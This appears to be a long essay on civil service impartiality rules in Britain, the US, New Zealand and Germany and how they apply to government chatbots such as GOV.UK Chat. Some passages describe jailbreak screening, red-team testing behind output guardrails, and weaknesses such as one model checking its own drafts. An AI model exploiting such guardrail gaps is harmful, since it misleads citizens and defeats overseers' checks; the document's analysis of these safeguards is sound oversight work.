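# Civil service impartiality and AI systems that speak for the state

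## The duties of officials and why they are being asked of AI systems

Civil service impartiality is the duty of a government's permanent staff to serve ministers of any party equally well, and to deal with members of the public on the merits of their cases. Many democracies have rules requiring this, which were written for people. Governments have since begun to answer the public's questions through official chatbots, which are AI systems that reply in the government's name. Britain's GOV.UK Chat uses only the guidance on the government's own website, according to *About GOV.UK Chat*. The United States opened America.gov in September 2026, and *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that its chatbot contradicted the president on the 2020 election and then stopped answering some political questions. A clerk at an enquiry desk could have looked up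 the rules for either response, but it is much less clear which rules apply to a chatbot and whom they bind.

For example, a government has raised the tax on fuel, and a citizen asks its official chatbot whether the tax is fair. What could a human official have replied?

Britain's most detailed written guidance on how officials should answer questions about policy covers appearances before parliamentary committees, which are tougher questioners than ordinary citizens. Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), also known as the Osmotherly Rules, officials should keep to questions of fact and explanation as far as possible. They should be ready to explain what a policy is, its justification and objectives "as the Government sees them", and how far it has met those objectives. They may not offer personal views or judgements on policy, and they should avoid discussing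 the merits of alternatives as far as possible. If the committee presses them further, they should reply that the question is one for the minister.

So the official may give the rate of the fuel tax, the date it starts and the exemptions. The official may also report that the government considers the tax fair because people who drive more pay more, and may supply official figures on what share of their income poorer households will pay, even if those figures embarrass the minister. The official may not call the tax fair or unfair, or say that the opposition's plan would be fairer. The words "as the Government sees them" matter because anyone can check whether the government considers the tax fair, while an official who says the tax is fair has made a judgement and taken a side.

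The Osmotherly Rules cover committee hearings, so they apply to a citizen's question only by analogy. The analogy seems sound, because the rules rest on the principle that officials speak as representatives of their ministers and never in a personal capacity, which is as true at an enquiry desk. But a refusal to answer disadvantages a citizen more than a committee, because a committee told "that is for the minister" can ask for the minister, while a citizen usually has nowhere so direct to go.

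### The four values

*The Civil Service code*, the statement of conduct for British civil servants, underlies these limits and is based on four values. Integrity means putting public duties ahead of private interests. Honesty means "being truthful and open". Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on "rigorous analysis of the evidence". Impartiality means both deciding each case only on its merits and giving the same quality of service to governments of any party.

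A list of what officials must and must not do follows each value. Under objectivity, they must present the options and facts accurately and must not ignore inconvenient ones, but they also must not frustrate a policy by declining to carry it out once ministers have decided on it. An official who believes that the fuel tax falls hardest on the poor must therefore show the minister the figures and, if the minister still decides to go ahead, collect the tax. Under honesty, officials must correct errors as soon as possible and must not knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament "or others", a phrase broad enough to include the citizen who asks about fuel.

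The Code has a statutory basis in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. Section 5 requires the Minister for the Civil Service, by convention the prime minister, to publish a code of conduct, and section 7 sets its minimum contents. Civil servants must serve whichever administration is lawfully in office, "whatever its political complexion", with integrity and honesty, and with objectivity and impartiality. Parliament grouped these values in two pairs because, under subsection (5), the code need not require the second pair of special advisers, the political appointees who assist ministers. A special adviser may argue the government's side but must still be honest. British law thus already provides a partisan role for people who work for ministers and keeps it separate from the permanent staff. An official chatbot that argued for the fuel tax would be doing a special adviser's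 job in a role meant for a civil servant.

The Institute for Government's explainer *Civil Service Code* traces the code to 1996, when the government first published it on the recommendation of a parliamentary committee, a civil service union and the Nolan Committee on Standards in Public Life. The code had no statutory force for its first fourteen years. Ministers can still add to it by laying a change before Parliament, without a vote; in 2015 they added a rule that officials need ministerial authorisation to speak to the media. Only an Act of Parliament can alter the minimum in section 7. Ministers could therefore add a paragraph on chatbots fairly easily, although it would bind only civil servants. They have not updated the text since March 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

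### Two kinds of impartiality

Impartiality covers two duties. General impartiality means treating people and cases on their merits, without unjustifiably favouring or discriminating against particular individuals or interests. Political impartiality means serving the present government fully while staying able to serve a later one of another party equally well. The Code requires officials to deserve their ministers' confidence while making sure that they could build the same relationship with a future government. They must not act on party-political considerations, use official resources for party purposes, or let their own politics determine their advice.

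An official can keep one of these duties and break the other. A licensing officer who moves friends' applications to the top of the pile breaks the duty of general impartiality, but may have no party preference. A tax officer who handles every return correctly but encloses a note criticising the opposition with each one treats all taxpayers alike and still breaks the Code. Chatbots can fail in the same two ways. A chatbot that gives fuller answers about fuel-tax refunds to people who write polished English breaches general impartiality, and perhaps equality law. If it tells every user in identical words that the tax is fair, it treats them equally but takes a political side. A test that compares how different users fare would miss this second fault.

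Politically impartial civil servants also work for one side at a time. They help to design the fuel tax and explain the reasons for it, and they do nothing comparable for the opposition's alternative. They are impartial because they would do as much for the other side after a change of government, so no single answer has to be balanced. AI researchers mostly mean something different by neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can fully attain it, though developers can usefully approximate it. A chatbot that gives only the government's case for the fuel tax fails by that definition, but it may meet the civil service standard if it attributes the case to the government and leaves out no inconvenient facts. A model's score on a test of the researchers' definition is therefore weak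 evidence about whether it meets the civil service standard.

### Why governments want a neutral staff

New Zealand's Public Service Commission, in *Political Neutrality*, explains the reasons for these duties more fully than the British Code does. It defines political neutrality as serving the elected government to the best of one's professional abilities, whatever one's own political opinions, and dates the principle in New Zealand to the Public Service Act 1912. The first reason is continuity, because staff who can work for successive governments preserve skill and institutional memory that would be lost if they were all replaced. The second is that ministers must have confidence that officials will not use their positions to pursue their own political aims. The third is that the public needs to know that the service will keep working whichever parties are in power. The British government's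 *Guidance on Diversity and Inclusion and Impartiality for Civil Servants* (2024) also appeals to the confidence of ministers and the public.

Public confidence matters most to people who voted against the government of the day. They cannot take their tax affairs to a rival office, so they depend on staff who answer to ministers they opposed. They need to be able to trust what those staff tell them they owe.

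The argument from continuity applies poorly to chatbots. An incoming government cannot replace its whole staff in a week without badly disrupting its work, but it can have a chatbot's instructions rewritten in an afternoon without losing any experience. Public confidence is still a reason for official chatbots to be politically impartial, however easily each government could install its own. If anything, it matters more here, since a slant in a chatbot reaches everyone who asks it a question, rather than only the people in one partisan clerk's queue. Citizens who notice that its answers on fuel tax changed tone after an election also have some reason to doubt its answers on filing deadlines. Ministers' confidence remains a concern too, as the first days of America.gov showed.

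The United States protects similar interests by narrower means. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Overview*, the Hatch Act of 1939 limits certain political activities of federal employees, and of some state and local employees who work on federally funded programmes. It is meant to keep the administration of federal programmes nonpartisan, protect employees from political coercion at work, and ensure that they advance on merit. The statute, as published on the federal government's GovInfo service, lets employees take an active part in campaigns but bars them from using their official authority to affect the result of an election. *The Hatch Act*, a handout from Army MWR, the US Army's welfare and recreation service, defines political activity as activity directed at the success or failure of a party or candidate. Most federal employees may not engage in it on duty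 or in the workplace.

On that definition, an American official who told a citizen that the fuel tax was unfair, without mentioning a party or candidate, would apparently not breach the Hatch Act. The same remark would be much riskier in New Zealand, where public servants may never voice personal political views in an official capacity if doing so raises questions about their neutrality. British officials could not defend it. An official chatbot could therefore satisfy the Hatch Act and still fall well short of the British Code.

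### Rules for employees, and a system that is not one

The Code's closing paragraph makes it part of the contract between British civil servants and their employer. Abena Oppong-Asare, answering for the Cabinet Office in June 2025, called compliance "a contractual obligation" in a reply that Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025) reproduces. The Institute for Government points out that the Code does not cover agency workers, consultants or contractors, and presumably it does not cover a company that supplies a language model either. The Hatch Act has a similar limit because its definitions, as printed by GovInfo, say an "employee" is an individual.

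Enforcement of the Code also assumes that officials are people. A civil servant who has a concern under the Code takes it to a manager or a nominated officer, and may then go to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body that can investigate and make recommendations but cannot punish. According to its web page *The Civil Service Code*, the Commission accepts such complaints only from serving civil servants. A citizen therefore cannot use the procedure to complain that an official, or a chatbot, told them the fuel tax was fair. If every other step fails, officials who feel unable to carry out an instruction have to resign. This is harsh, but it means that a minister who wants something improper done has to find a person willing to do it.

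A model has no contract to breach, no post to resign and no political rights for the rules to restrict. Much of New Zealand's guidance, on party membership, unions and private social media accounts, therefore does not apply to it. Human officials stay careful even when nobody is checking because they know their next minister may belong to the party they have just insulted. A model has no career across governments, so it lacks this incentive.

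An American court case shows that the legality of a partisan government message can depend on whether it is sent in an employee's name. During the government shutdown of 2025, the Education Department replaced its employees' out-of-office emails with text that blamed Democrats. *Judge says Education Dept. partisan out-of-office emails violated First Amendment* (Turner, 2025) reported that a federal judge found this violated the employees' right to free speech. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the administration had argued that the automated replies were the department's own speech. The judge, Cooper, answered that the department could blame Democrats for the shutdown but could not use its employees to do so, because they had not signed up to be "a billboard for any given administration's partisan views". The employees' rights would not prevent a chatbot from giving the same message,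 since the department would not be using any employee's name, though some other law might still forbid it.

This leaves the people who build and run the system. Somebody in government picks the language model, writes the system prompt, selects the documents for retrieval and sets the guardrails. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model and that users normally do not see. Retrieval means looking up passages in a chosen collection of documents and giving them to the model to answer from. The British government's *AI Insights* recommends it for bringing an organisation's own data into a model's answers. A guardrail is a separate check that blocks certain questions or answers. Whether the citizen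 reads "the government considers the tax fair" or "the tax is fair" may depend on one line in the prompt, or on whether the collection contains ministerial press releases.

The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) accordingly places its duties on these people. Because nobody can review a chatbot's replies in real time, they must test the system fully before launch and check it regularly afterwards. They must also label its replies as automated. Officials who use a language model for their own drafting are in an easier position, because they can read the draft before anyone else does. Government Transformation's *New guide published to help Civil Servants use AI responsibly* describes advice from a Cambridge researcher, Aleksei Turobov, that such use should align with the Civil Service Code.

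The Code already covers some uses of AI. It forbids civil servants to use official resources for party-political purposes, and an official chatbot is surely an official resource. A civil servant who wrote a partisan system prompt at a minister's request would breach the Code, much as they would by writing a partisan leaflet.

The harder case is a political leaning that nobody chose, which a model can acquire in training before any official has used it. Under the Code, civil servants must not let "your personal political views" determine their advice or actions, but a leaning that comes from training data is no civil servant's personal view. The official who selected the model may have acted in good faith, and the Code never applied to the company's engineers. Arguably, the duty of objectivity, which includes presenting facts accurately, obliges officials to check for such a leaning before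 they release the system to the public. When ministers last revised the Code in 2015, nobody had to decide how thoroughly officials must check or how much of a leaning they may tolerate.

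## How a government chatbot composes an answer, and whose speech it is

How closely officials can check a chatbot for political content depends on how it produces its answers. GOV.UK Chat is a useful case because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has published much of the design. GDS, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, made a prototype in July 2023 and invited 1,000 people to try it later that year, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

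In the two public pilots that followed, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions of a web version, and 641 people then asked 2,670 in a test version of the government's phone app, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools scored the accuracy of the answers at 76% in the earliest benchmark and 90% in the latest. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, so many answers failed because they dealt with only part of the question. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, after an average wait of 10.7 seconds.

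All users of the GOV.UK app gained access to the chatbot on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and it officially launched on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Political parties argue about all of these subjects, although most of the people asking presumably wanted a rate or a deadline. The potential audience is much larger, since the app had 563,000 registered users according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

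The language model behind the chatbot has changed at least twice. The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the web pilot used GPT-4o. An official transparency record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *About GOV.UK Chat*, last updated in March 2026, describes the model only as the one behind Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, without giving a version. The Government Digital Service designed the system to accept newer models, so the version may have changed again.

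### One question, step by step

Suppose a driver opens the app and types "Is the new fuel tax fair?" Software first searches the question for personal data, such as a phone number or a card number, and rejects it if it contains any. A language model then checks whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, which means tricking the system into an improper answer. The system blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts that users made during the two pilots. The driver's question should pass both checks.

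Next the model classifies what the driver wants. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the model picks from a fixed set of response strategies, including separate ones for greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer, and that it can also ask the user to clarify. The driver will probably get a short refusal if the model classes the question as a request for an opinion, while a question classed as being about fuel tax starts the search for documents. Political questions were an early concern at this stage. In the UK government's press release *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses* (November 2024), ministers' staff described measures against queries that might "force the chatbot to take a political position".

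Classifying questions can favour one side even if nobody intends it. A critic of a fuel tax might ask "Why are you punishing drivers?" and a supporter might ask "How will the fuel tax reduce pollution?" If the classifier rejected the critic's question as hostile and answered the supporter's, only the supporter would get information from the government.

If the question gets through, the system searches GOV.UK for passages to use in its answer. The site has more than 700,000 pages, and the search index held about 100,000 of them in October 2025. The figure given at launch was 80,000 pages of guidance. Software splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, and a second model, Amazon's Titan, turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Titan does the same with the driver's question, and the system fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.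 This lets it find a passage on fuel duty even if the driver wrote "petrol tax".

The choice of pages limits which facts and arguments can reach the driver. The team filters out pages that are likely to contain personal data, along with some others that it considers unsuitable for a chatbot. It lists the permitted types of document in a configuration file, according to the Government Digital Service's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* Guidance on a fuel tax would give the rate, the start date and the exemptions, and would seldom argue for the tax. If the file admits only guidance, most of the government's advocacy is excluded before the model writes an answer, though adding press releases to the list would bring it back.

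The same boundary keeps out some inconvenient facts. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice*, the chatbot has no access to separate government websites, such as the Office for National Statistics site. A human official could look up what the tax costs poorer households and tell the driver, but the chatbot can do so only if a department has published the figures on an indexed GOV.UK page. A department has little reason to include them on a page about how to pay.

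Departments write these pages, and whenever one publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index. If a department rewrote its fuel-tax page to open with "a fairer deal for drivers", that phrase would enter the material the chatbot uses for its answers without any decision by the chatbot team.

The system then reorders the passages. Staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, so that more current and relevant content comes first. Favouring current pages suits civil service impartiality, since it leads the chatbot to explain the present government's tax and not the last one's. But the weights could also bias an answer. If the index held both policy papers and technical guidance, a heavier weight for policy papers would move the government's reasons to the top, and the driver could not tell.

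The best passages go to Claude with their headings, a description of each page and the system prompt. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, write in GOV.UK's style and ignore its training data. No model can follow that last instruction completely, because its command of English and its ability to pick out what matters in a passage both come from training. Matthew Gregory, then the service's lead data scientist for GOV.UK, described the effect more carefully in 2024, when he told a reader that prompting made the system rely "mainly on the context and not knowledge in its weights" (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The instruction is still worth including. When the Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 artificially generated citizen questions to leading general-purpose models and compared the replies with official answers,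 the results cast doubt on whether the models could be trusted on government services.

A political leaning in the base model could affect what an answer emphasises. Two accurate summaries of the same page may open differently, one with the exemption for rural drivers and the other with the extra cost per litre. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, told a reader in 2026 that the team had chosen its model for accuracy within an acceptable response time, and did not mention political leaning. The six criteria the Government Digital Service uses to judge each new version cover areas such as factual accuracy, completeness and how strictly answers follow the retrieved pages, but not impartiality. The closest criterion is "reputational safety", which concerns inappropriate or inaccurate content. An answer that attacked the opposition would surely fail it, but one that subtly flattered the government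 might not be seen as a reputational risk.

Before the driver sees the draft, the system sends it back to a language model for checking. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (July 2024), a decision record, explains that the team added this step after colleagues trying to make the chatbot misbehave exposed problems that the team did not think better prompting could solve. The team considered a separate check for each rule, which would have been more transparent, but chose a single combined check because it was faster and cheaper. It worried about blocking good answers and accepted that some bad ones would get through in a closed pilot.

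In this check the model compares the draft with a numbered set of rules and returns the numbers of any that the draft breaks. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, documentation last updated in April 2026, gives examples of what the rules should exclude: personal information, advice on anything illegal, and "political rhetoric", which it does not define. The rules are in a private repository, although the application as a whole has an open licence, according to the Government Digital Service's *Application: govuk-chat*. An outsider therefore cannot tell what the team counts as political rhetoric.

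"Political rhetoric" is an awkward name for what civil servants must avoid. A check for rhetoric might well pass the sentence "The fuel tax is fair because people who drive more pay more", which is calm and contains no slogan, but a British official could not say it to the driver. The 2024 press release's wording, about taking a political position, describes the duty more accurately.

The October 2025 record lists only two models, Titan for the search and Claude Sonnet 4 for the remaining steps, so the model that wrote the draft also judged it. If training had led Claude to treat a contested claim as fact, it could include the claim in an answer and then fail to flag it. A model from another developer, or a person reading a sample of answers, would be less likely to make the same mistake.

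An answer that passes appears in the app with links to the pages behind it. A refusal can come from different steps. Ruby Flanagan of the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. At first it replied that it could not give advice or could not answer, which appears to have come from the classifier. On the third attempt it displayed a message that the response had not met the content guidelines, so the system had apparently written an answer and then withheld it.

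### Three views of whose speech it is

No official wrote the answer on the driver's screen or saw it before the driver did. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), gives a real example. The group tested the chatbot on the government's own app by asking whether capital gains tax, which is due on the increase in an asset's value, would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot answered that it would not, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so there may be tax to pay.

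On one view the chatbot is a tool that officials use, like a calculator or a template for letters, and the Code applies to how they use it. This view puts duties on people who already have them and matches the government's own guidance, which makes officials responsible for testing a chatbot before release. But a tool's user normally looks at the result before passing it on. An official who miscalculates a tax bill with a spreadsheet has still sent the bill, but the only person who used the chatbot on the question about the house was the person asking. We can use the tool view to judge whether officials built and tested the chatbot carefully. If they did, then on this view the sentence "no tax is due" has no speaker, which is hard to accept when it appeared under the government's name.

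The answer can instead count as a publication of the department, like a leaflet or a page on GOV.UK. A leaflet is the department's statement whichever employee drafted it, even if the minister never opened it. The government presents the chatbot similarly. The Government Digital Service manages it "on behalf of the Crown", according to the service's *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025). The service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that "users can trust the answer comes from government". The Trump administration made a similar argument about the Education Department's out-of-office emails.

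I do not think the main objection defeats this view. The objection is that somebody approves a leaflet before it goes out, whereas the British government admitted in its 2024 press release that it "cannot predict and fully control every response".

A department that publishes by a method it cannot fully predict has accepted that some results will be bad, and it chose that method for its own benefit as well as the public's. A better objection is that users can manipulate the system. If someone tricks the chatbot into insulting the leader of the opposition, the words are largely the user's, and it would be odd to treat them as the department's opinion. But the driver and the person with the house asked honest questions where the government had invited them to ask.

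Treating answers as publications also suggests how to correct them. A department that finds a mistake in a leaflet withdraws it and prints a corrected version. GOV.UK Chat's answers reach one person at a time, which makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. But the service stores questions and answers for 12 months and keeps each user's conversation history, so it could probably trace other people who received the same wrong answer about gifts of property.

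The remaining view is that the chatbot is an agent with duties of its own, more like a clerk than a leaflet. This view has some merit. The Government Digital Service writes that the model "autonomously selects" a response strategy, and a developer can write a rule such as "do not give opinions on policy" into the prompt and then measure how often the model complies. Many of the Code's duties make sense as standards of this kind for a model's behaviour.

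It is much less clear that the chatbot could answer for a breach. Several components produced the statement about the house, including a search index, a ranking formula and a model that wrote the draft and then approved it, and it is hard to say which of them would be the clerk. The team can also replace the model, as it has done before. If Claude Sonnet 4 had had a duty to give the taxpayer a correction, that duty would have ended with the next upgrade, while the department and its app remained. If officials could say that the chatbot breached its duty, they would also have an excuse for not examining the prompt.

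The publication view, which treats the answer as the department's statement, is therefore the best account of whose speech it is. The tool view is more useful for the separate question of whether any official did wrong, because it directs attention to what people chose, tested and ignored.

### What a warning about errors changes

The government tells users that the chatbot makes mistakes. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes three introductory screens for new users, one of which asks them to check answers against the linked pages. The terms and conditions make the user "responsible for checking the accuracy" of the answers. The "Human review" entry in the transparency record describes checks by the citizen and mentions no official.

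These warnings affect who pays for a mistake. According to Which?, wrong advice may bind HMRC, the British tax authority, only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. Since the app repeatedly displays warnings to double-check its answers, Which? thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to be enough to get a penalty overturned. Someone who gave away a house relying on the answer would still owe any tax due and might also be fined.

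A government chatbot's statement remains the government's even when it comes with a caution. A clerk who says "I think there's no tax to pay, but check the website" has still told the taxpayer, on behalf of the office, that there is no tax to pay. The caution affects how far the taxpayer should rely on the clerk, but the office is still the source of the statement.

There is some evidence that users do not fully heed the caution either. In 2024, the Government Digital Service reported that some users in the 2023 pilot had underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because of "the credibility and duty of care associated with the GOV.UK brand". It did not report how many, its survey had only 157 responses, and it has since redesigned the warnings. In later research, users expected such warnings and appreciated the links for checking. Still, the 2024 finding points to a difficulty, because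 the GOV.UK name makes people want to use the chatbot but can also lead them to discount the warning. The government has continued to use that name to promote the chatbot. At the launch, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised "clear, reliable information in people's hands in seconds".

The wording of an answer can also undermine the warning. When LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter fuel payment, the chatbot began with a confident "No", which was right only if the person's total income stayed below £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG feared that people would stop reading after the first line.

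Political statements are a different problem, because the warning that AI makes mistakes is about accuracy. A driver who reads that the fuel tax is fair can follow the links and confirm the rate, but no guidance page can confirm that the tax is fair. The driver also cannot tell from the warning that the sentence may be the government's side of an argument. The words "the government considers the tax fair" would make that clear.

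### Who could have breached the Code

Suppose the chatbot does tell the driver that the fuel tax is fair. The minister cannot have breached the Civil Service Code, because it binds only civil servants. The separate Ministerial Code forbids ministers to ask officials to act against the Civil Service Code, so a minister who had demanded the sentence would have broken the Ministerial Code. For everything else the minister answers to Parliament, which can embarrass them over a bad answer without showing that anyone intended it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question about the chatbot's accuracy and safeguards, which Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government in March 2026.

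The Code does not cover Anthropic's staff either. The company trained the model, advised on its use and, according to Lloyd's reply, worked with the team on the guardrails. It therefore had some influence over how answers are written and checked. But the model runs in accounts that the Government Digital Service controls, and Anthropic does not see the questions. Any duty of impartiality it owes would have to come from its contract or its own policies.

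The transparency record names the Director of Products and Services as senior responsible owner, the person who answers for the project inside government, and a team of civil servants builds the chatbot. People bound by the Code control every step at which political content could enter, except the training of the base model. Adding ministers' speeches to the index to promote the tax would breach the Code as plainly as writing a partisan prompt. A senior responsible owner would arguably also breach it by releasing the chatbot after seeing test results in which it kept endorsing government policy, since the duty of objectivity forbids ignoring inconvenient facts.

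Perhaps more often, nobody will have done anything of the sort. A Treasury official writes on a GOV.UK page that the government considers the tax fair, which is proper. The search finds the passage, the model shortens it to "the tax is fair", and the output check passes it because it contains no rhetoric. The department has taken a political position in front of a citizen, but it would be hard to name an official who broke the Code.

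An official who learned that the chatbot was calling the tax fair and left it running could no longer blame the model, because the Code requires civil servants to correct errors as soon as possible. Staff could learn of the problem in two ways. The service monitors live conversations and sends possible problems to them for review, and users can report a bad answer through the app.

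## Serving the government without serving its party

When a chatbot calls the fuel tax fair, staff need an exact standard to decide what it should have said instead. Political impartiality is the duty to serve the current government fully while staying fit to serve its successors. *Political Impartiality*, a chapter of a guide to working in the British civil service, quotes a 2014 speech in which Martin Donnelly, then the top official of a British department, expressed this duty as a comparison between ministers. He argued that if officials would refuse a service to a minister from one party, they should refuse it to a minister from any other party in the same position. An official who delays work on the fuel tax because they dislike it is not serving the current government fully, and one who mocks the opposition's alternative would find it hard to serve the opposition if it won.

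This duty allows civil servants to hold political views, though people often assume it forbids them. The chapter retells a story from Barbara Hosking, who worked in Downing Street for both a Labour and a Conservative prime minister. An information officer on the extreme right served the left-wing minister Tony Benn and "worked flat out for him". His opinions would have been a breach only if they had affected his work. Similarly, a model can be judged by whether its answers show a political leaning, without settling whether it holds opinions at all.

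The duty also differs from balance between parties. George Eustice, a former minister, has said that civil service impartiality is nothing like the BBC's. Officials work for one government at a time, whereas a broadcaster gives rival parties a hearing. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, said that officials should be "impartial, but not neutral" and compared them to a rugby referee who takes no side but applies the rules firmly. The comparison is imperfect because civil servants help ministers with their tactics every day, and a referee does not help either team. An official chatbot that explains the fuel tax also works for the government, so its role is not to judge between the government and its critics.

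Impartial officials still work under ministers. The Institute for Government points out that the Act that gave the Civil Service Code its legal force also gave the prime minister, as minister for the civil service, the power to manage the service. In September 2020 the cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, had to tell officials that working on the UK Internal Market Bill would not breach the Code because ministers had deemed the bill legal, even though it might break international law. A chatbot that withheld the government's reasons for the fuel tax in order to look independent would be doing the job badly.

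### Tests written for press officers

The British government already has tests for what its staff may publish. Under the Government Communication Service's *Propriety and ethics guidance for government communicators*, a communication should be relevant to government responsibilities, objective and explanatory, not party political, and good value for public money. An earlier version, *Propriety Guidance* (2020), noted that successive administrations had applied the same basic criteria, which is some evidence that ministers find them acceptable.

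Relevance limits communications to areas where the government has direct and significant responsibilities, so they can cover the fuel tax rate but not the opposition leader's voting record on fuel. Press officers seldom have to think about this because they choose their subjects. With a chatbot, users choose the subject, so its builders have to decide in advance which questions fall outside those areas.

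To be objective and explanatory, a communication must avoid bias in its presentation and its choice of information, and it must not attack groups that oppose a policy. If the retrieved pages cover both the expected fall in pollution and the extra cost to rural drivers, an answer that gave only the pollution figures would be biased, even if every sentence in it were true.

Officials may give a minister's justification for a policy, but not in party terms, and they may not present a policy as belonging to a party. They could therefore say that "the government introduced the tax to reduce pollution", but not that "the tax delivers the governing party's manifesto promise". Their communications must also not be *liable* to misrepresentation as party political. This standard is hard for a chatbot to meet, because any user can post a screenshot of one answer without the rest of a long conversation.

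The value-for-money test is much less effective at preventing partisan answers from a chatbot. Printing and postage used to make a partisan leaflet expensive, and an auditor could ask who had approved the bill. Once a chatbot is running, adding a sentence that flatters the governing party to every answer on fuel tax costs almost nothing. Auditors can still apply the test to the decision to build the service, but it will rarely help them identify a partisan answer.

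Another rule in the guidance is that publicity on politically controversial issues should not generally reach people unsolicited, unless the information clearly and directly affects their interests. This rule fits chatbots well. If a driver asks when the tax starts and the chatbot adds a paragraph on why the tax is needed, the driver has received unsolicited publicity.

Under the guidance, though, press officers should be objective but should also "make as positive a case as the facts warrant". *Political Impartiality* takes this to mean that communications teams may omit inconvenient facts and opposing arguments as long as the overall message is not misleading. It adds that an individual official outside such a team should not applaud a policy, since they may soon be working for a minister who opposes it. A journalist who hears the positive case from a press officer can ring the opposition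 before writing anything, but the driver with a question about their own tax will probably ring nobody. A chatbot that answers enquiries should therefore meet the stricter standard set for individual officials, giving the government's reasons when asked but not promoting the policy.

The guidance also bars public relations firms from representing ministers, because only civil servants who answer to ministers may explain ministers' policies on their behalf. Read literally, this rule might exclude a language model from a private company. This is mostly not a problem if the chatbot's answer counts as a publication of the department, but the reason for the rule is still sound. If the supplier had trained the model to give the supplier's own position on fuel taxes, a company that does not answer to ministers would be explaining their policy.

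### Germany's rule protects the competing parties

British officials owe impartiality to the governments they serve, including future ones. In Germany, political parties have a right to the state's neutrality and can enforce it in court. The Federal Constitutional Court derives this right from Article 21 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, under which parties take part in forming the people's political will. The court reasons that this will has to pass from the people to the state, and that a government reverses the direction if it uses the state's resources to help or harm a party.

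Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing opposition party, planned a march in Berlin in November 2015 under the slogan "Red Card for Merkel". Johanna Wanka, the education minister, replied in a press release on her ministry's website that the red card should go to the AfD and that its spokespeople were helping to radicalise society. In *Judgment of the Second Senate of 27 February 2018* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that she had violated the party's right to equal opportunities. She had used the ministry's website and coat of arms, which her competitors did not have, and her statement neither explained the government's refugee policy nor answered criticism of it.

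The court held that the government may explain its policies, correct false statements of fact and firmly reject unfair attacks, as long as it does so objectively. The government has no "right to counter-attack" in kind, either during election campaigns or outside them.

Angela Merkel lost a closer case. In February 2020 the parliament of the state of Thuringia elected a premier, apparently with AfD votes. At a press conference during an official visit to South Africa, Merkel, then chancellor, called the election unforgivable, asked for its result to be undone and described it as "a bad day for democracy". Two government websites published the transcript. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 15 June 2022* (2022) held, by five votes to three, that the remarks and their publication had violated the AfD's rights. The majority accepted that protecting the government's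 stability or Germany's standing abroad could justify taking sides, but found that the government had not shown that either was in danger. The wish to keep a complete record did not justify publishing the transcript either.

Much of this reasoning applies to chatbots. The judges asked how a reasonable citizen would understand the words, and held that a statement can harm a party even if the speaker did not intend it to. By that standard, a department whose chatbot disparaged the opposition could not defend itself by showing that nobody had chosen the model's political bias.

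A government lawyer might reply that a chatbot only answers questions, but that argument looks weak. The court did say that supplying a statement in response to a specific request would need a "fundamentally different assessment" from publishing it unprompted, but it was discussing requests for a record of something the chancellor had already said. A chatbot composes a new statement, on a service the government has invited people to use.

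The duty has exceptions. In April 2025, Rhineland-Palatinate's constitutional court dismissed an AfD complaint because the premier's statements about the party were justified to protect the free democratic order, according to the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Verfassungsgerichtshof Rheinland-Pfalz* (2025). The Landtag's *Keine Pflicht zur Neutralität während der parlamentarischen Debatte* (2025) reports that another state court confirmed the duty for ministers' official statements but did not apply it to parliamentary debate.

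Critics think the court has gone too far. The Verfassungsblog article *Das Merkel-Urteil verpasst die Chance, den Willen zur Verfassung zu stärken* (2022) objected that the court had overstretched its case law on neutrality. *Parlamentarische oder „neutrale“ Regierung* describes how the courts took a duty that statute imposes on officials and extended it to ministers.

In her dissent, Justice Wallrabenstein made the fullest case against the Merkel ruling. She argued that governing is political work, and that citizens expect neutrality from ministers only when they carry out administrative functions. In her view, a government that pretends to be neutral hides choices that voters should be able to hold it to account for. She would have let ministers take sides in what they say and barred them only from spending public money on party purposes. She did not extend this freedom to public information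 on specific subjects such as health risks, welfare benefits and consumer rights. She considered this administration, which courts can hold to standards of accuracy, objectivity and restraint.

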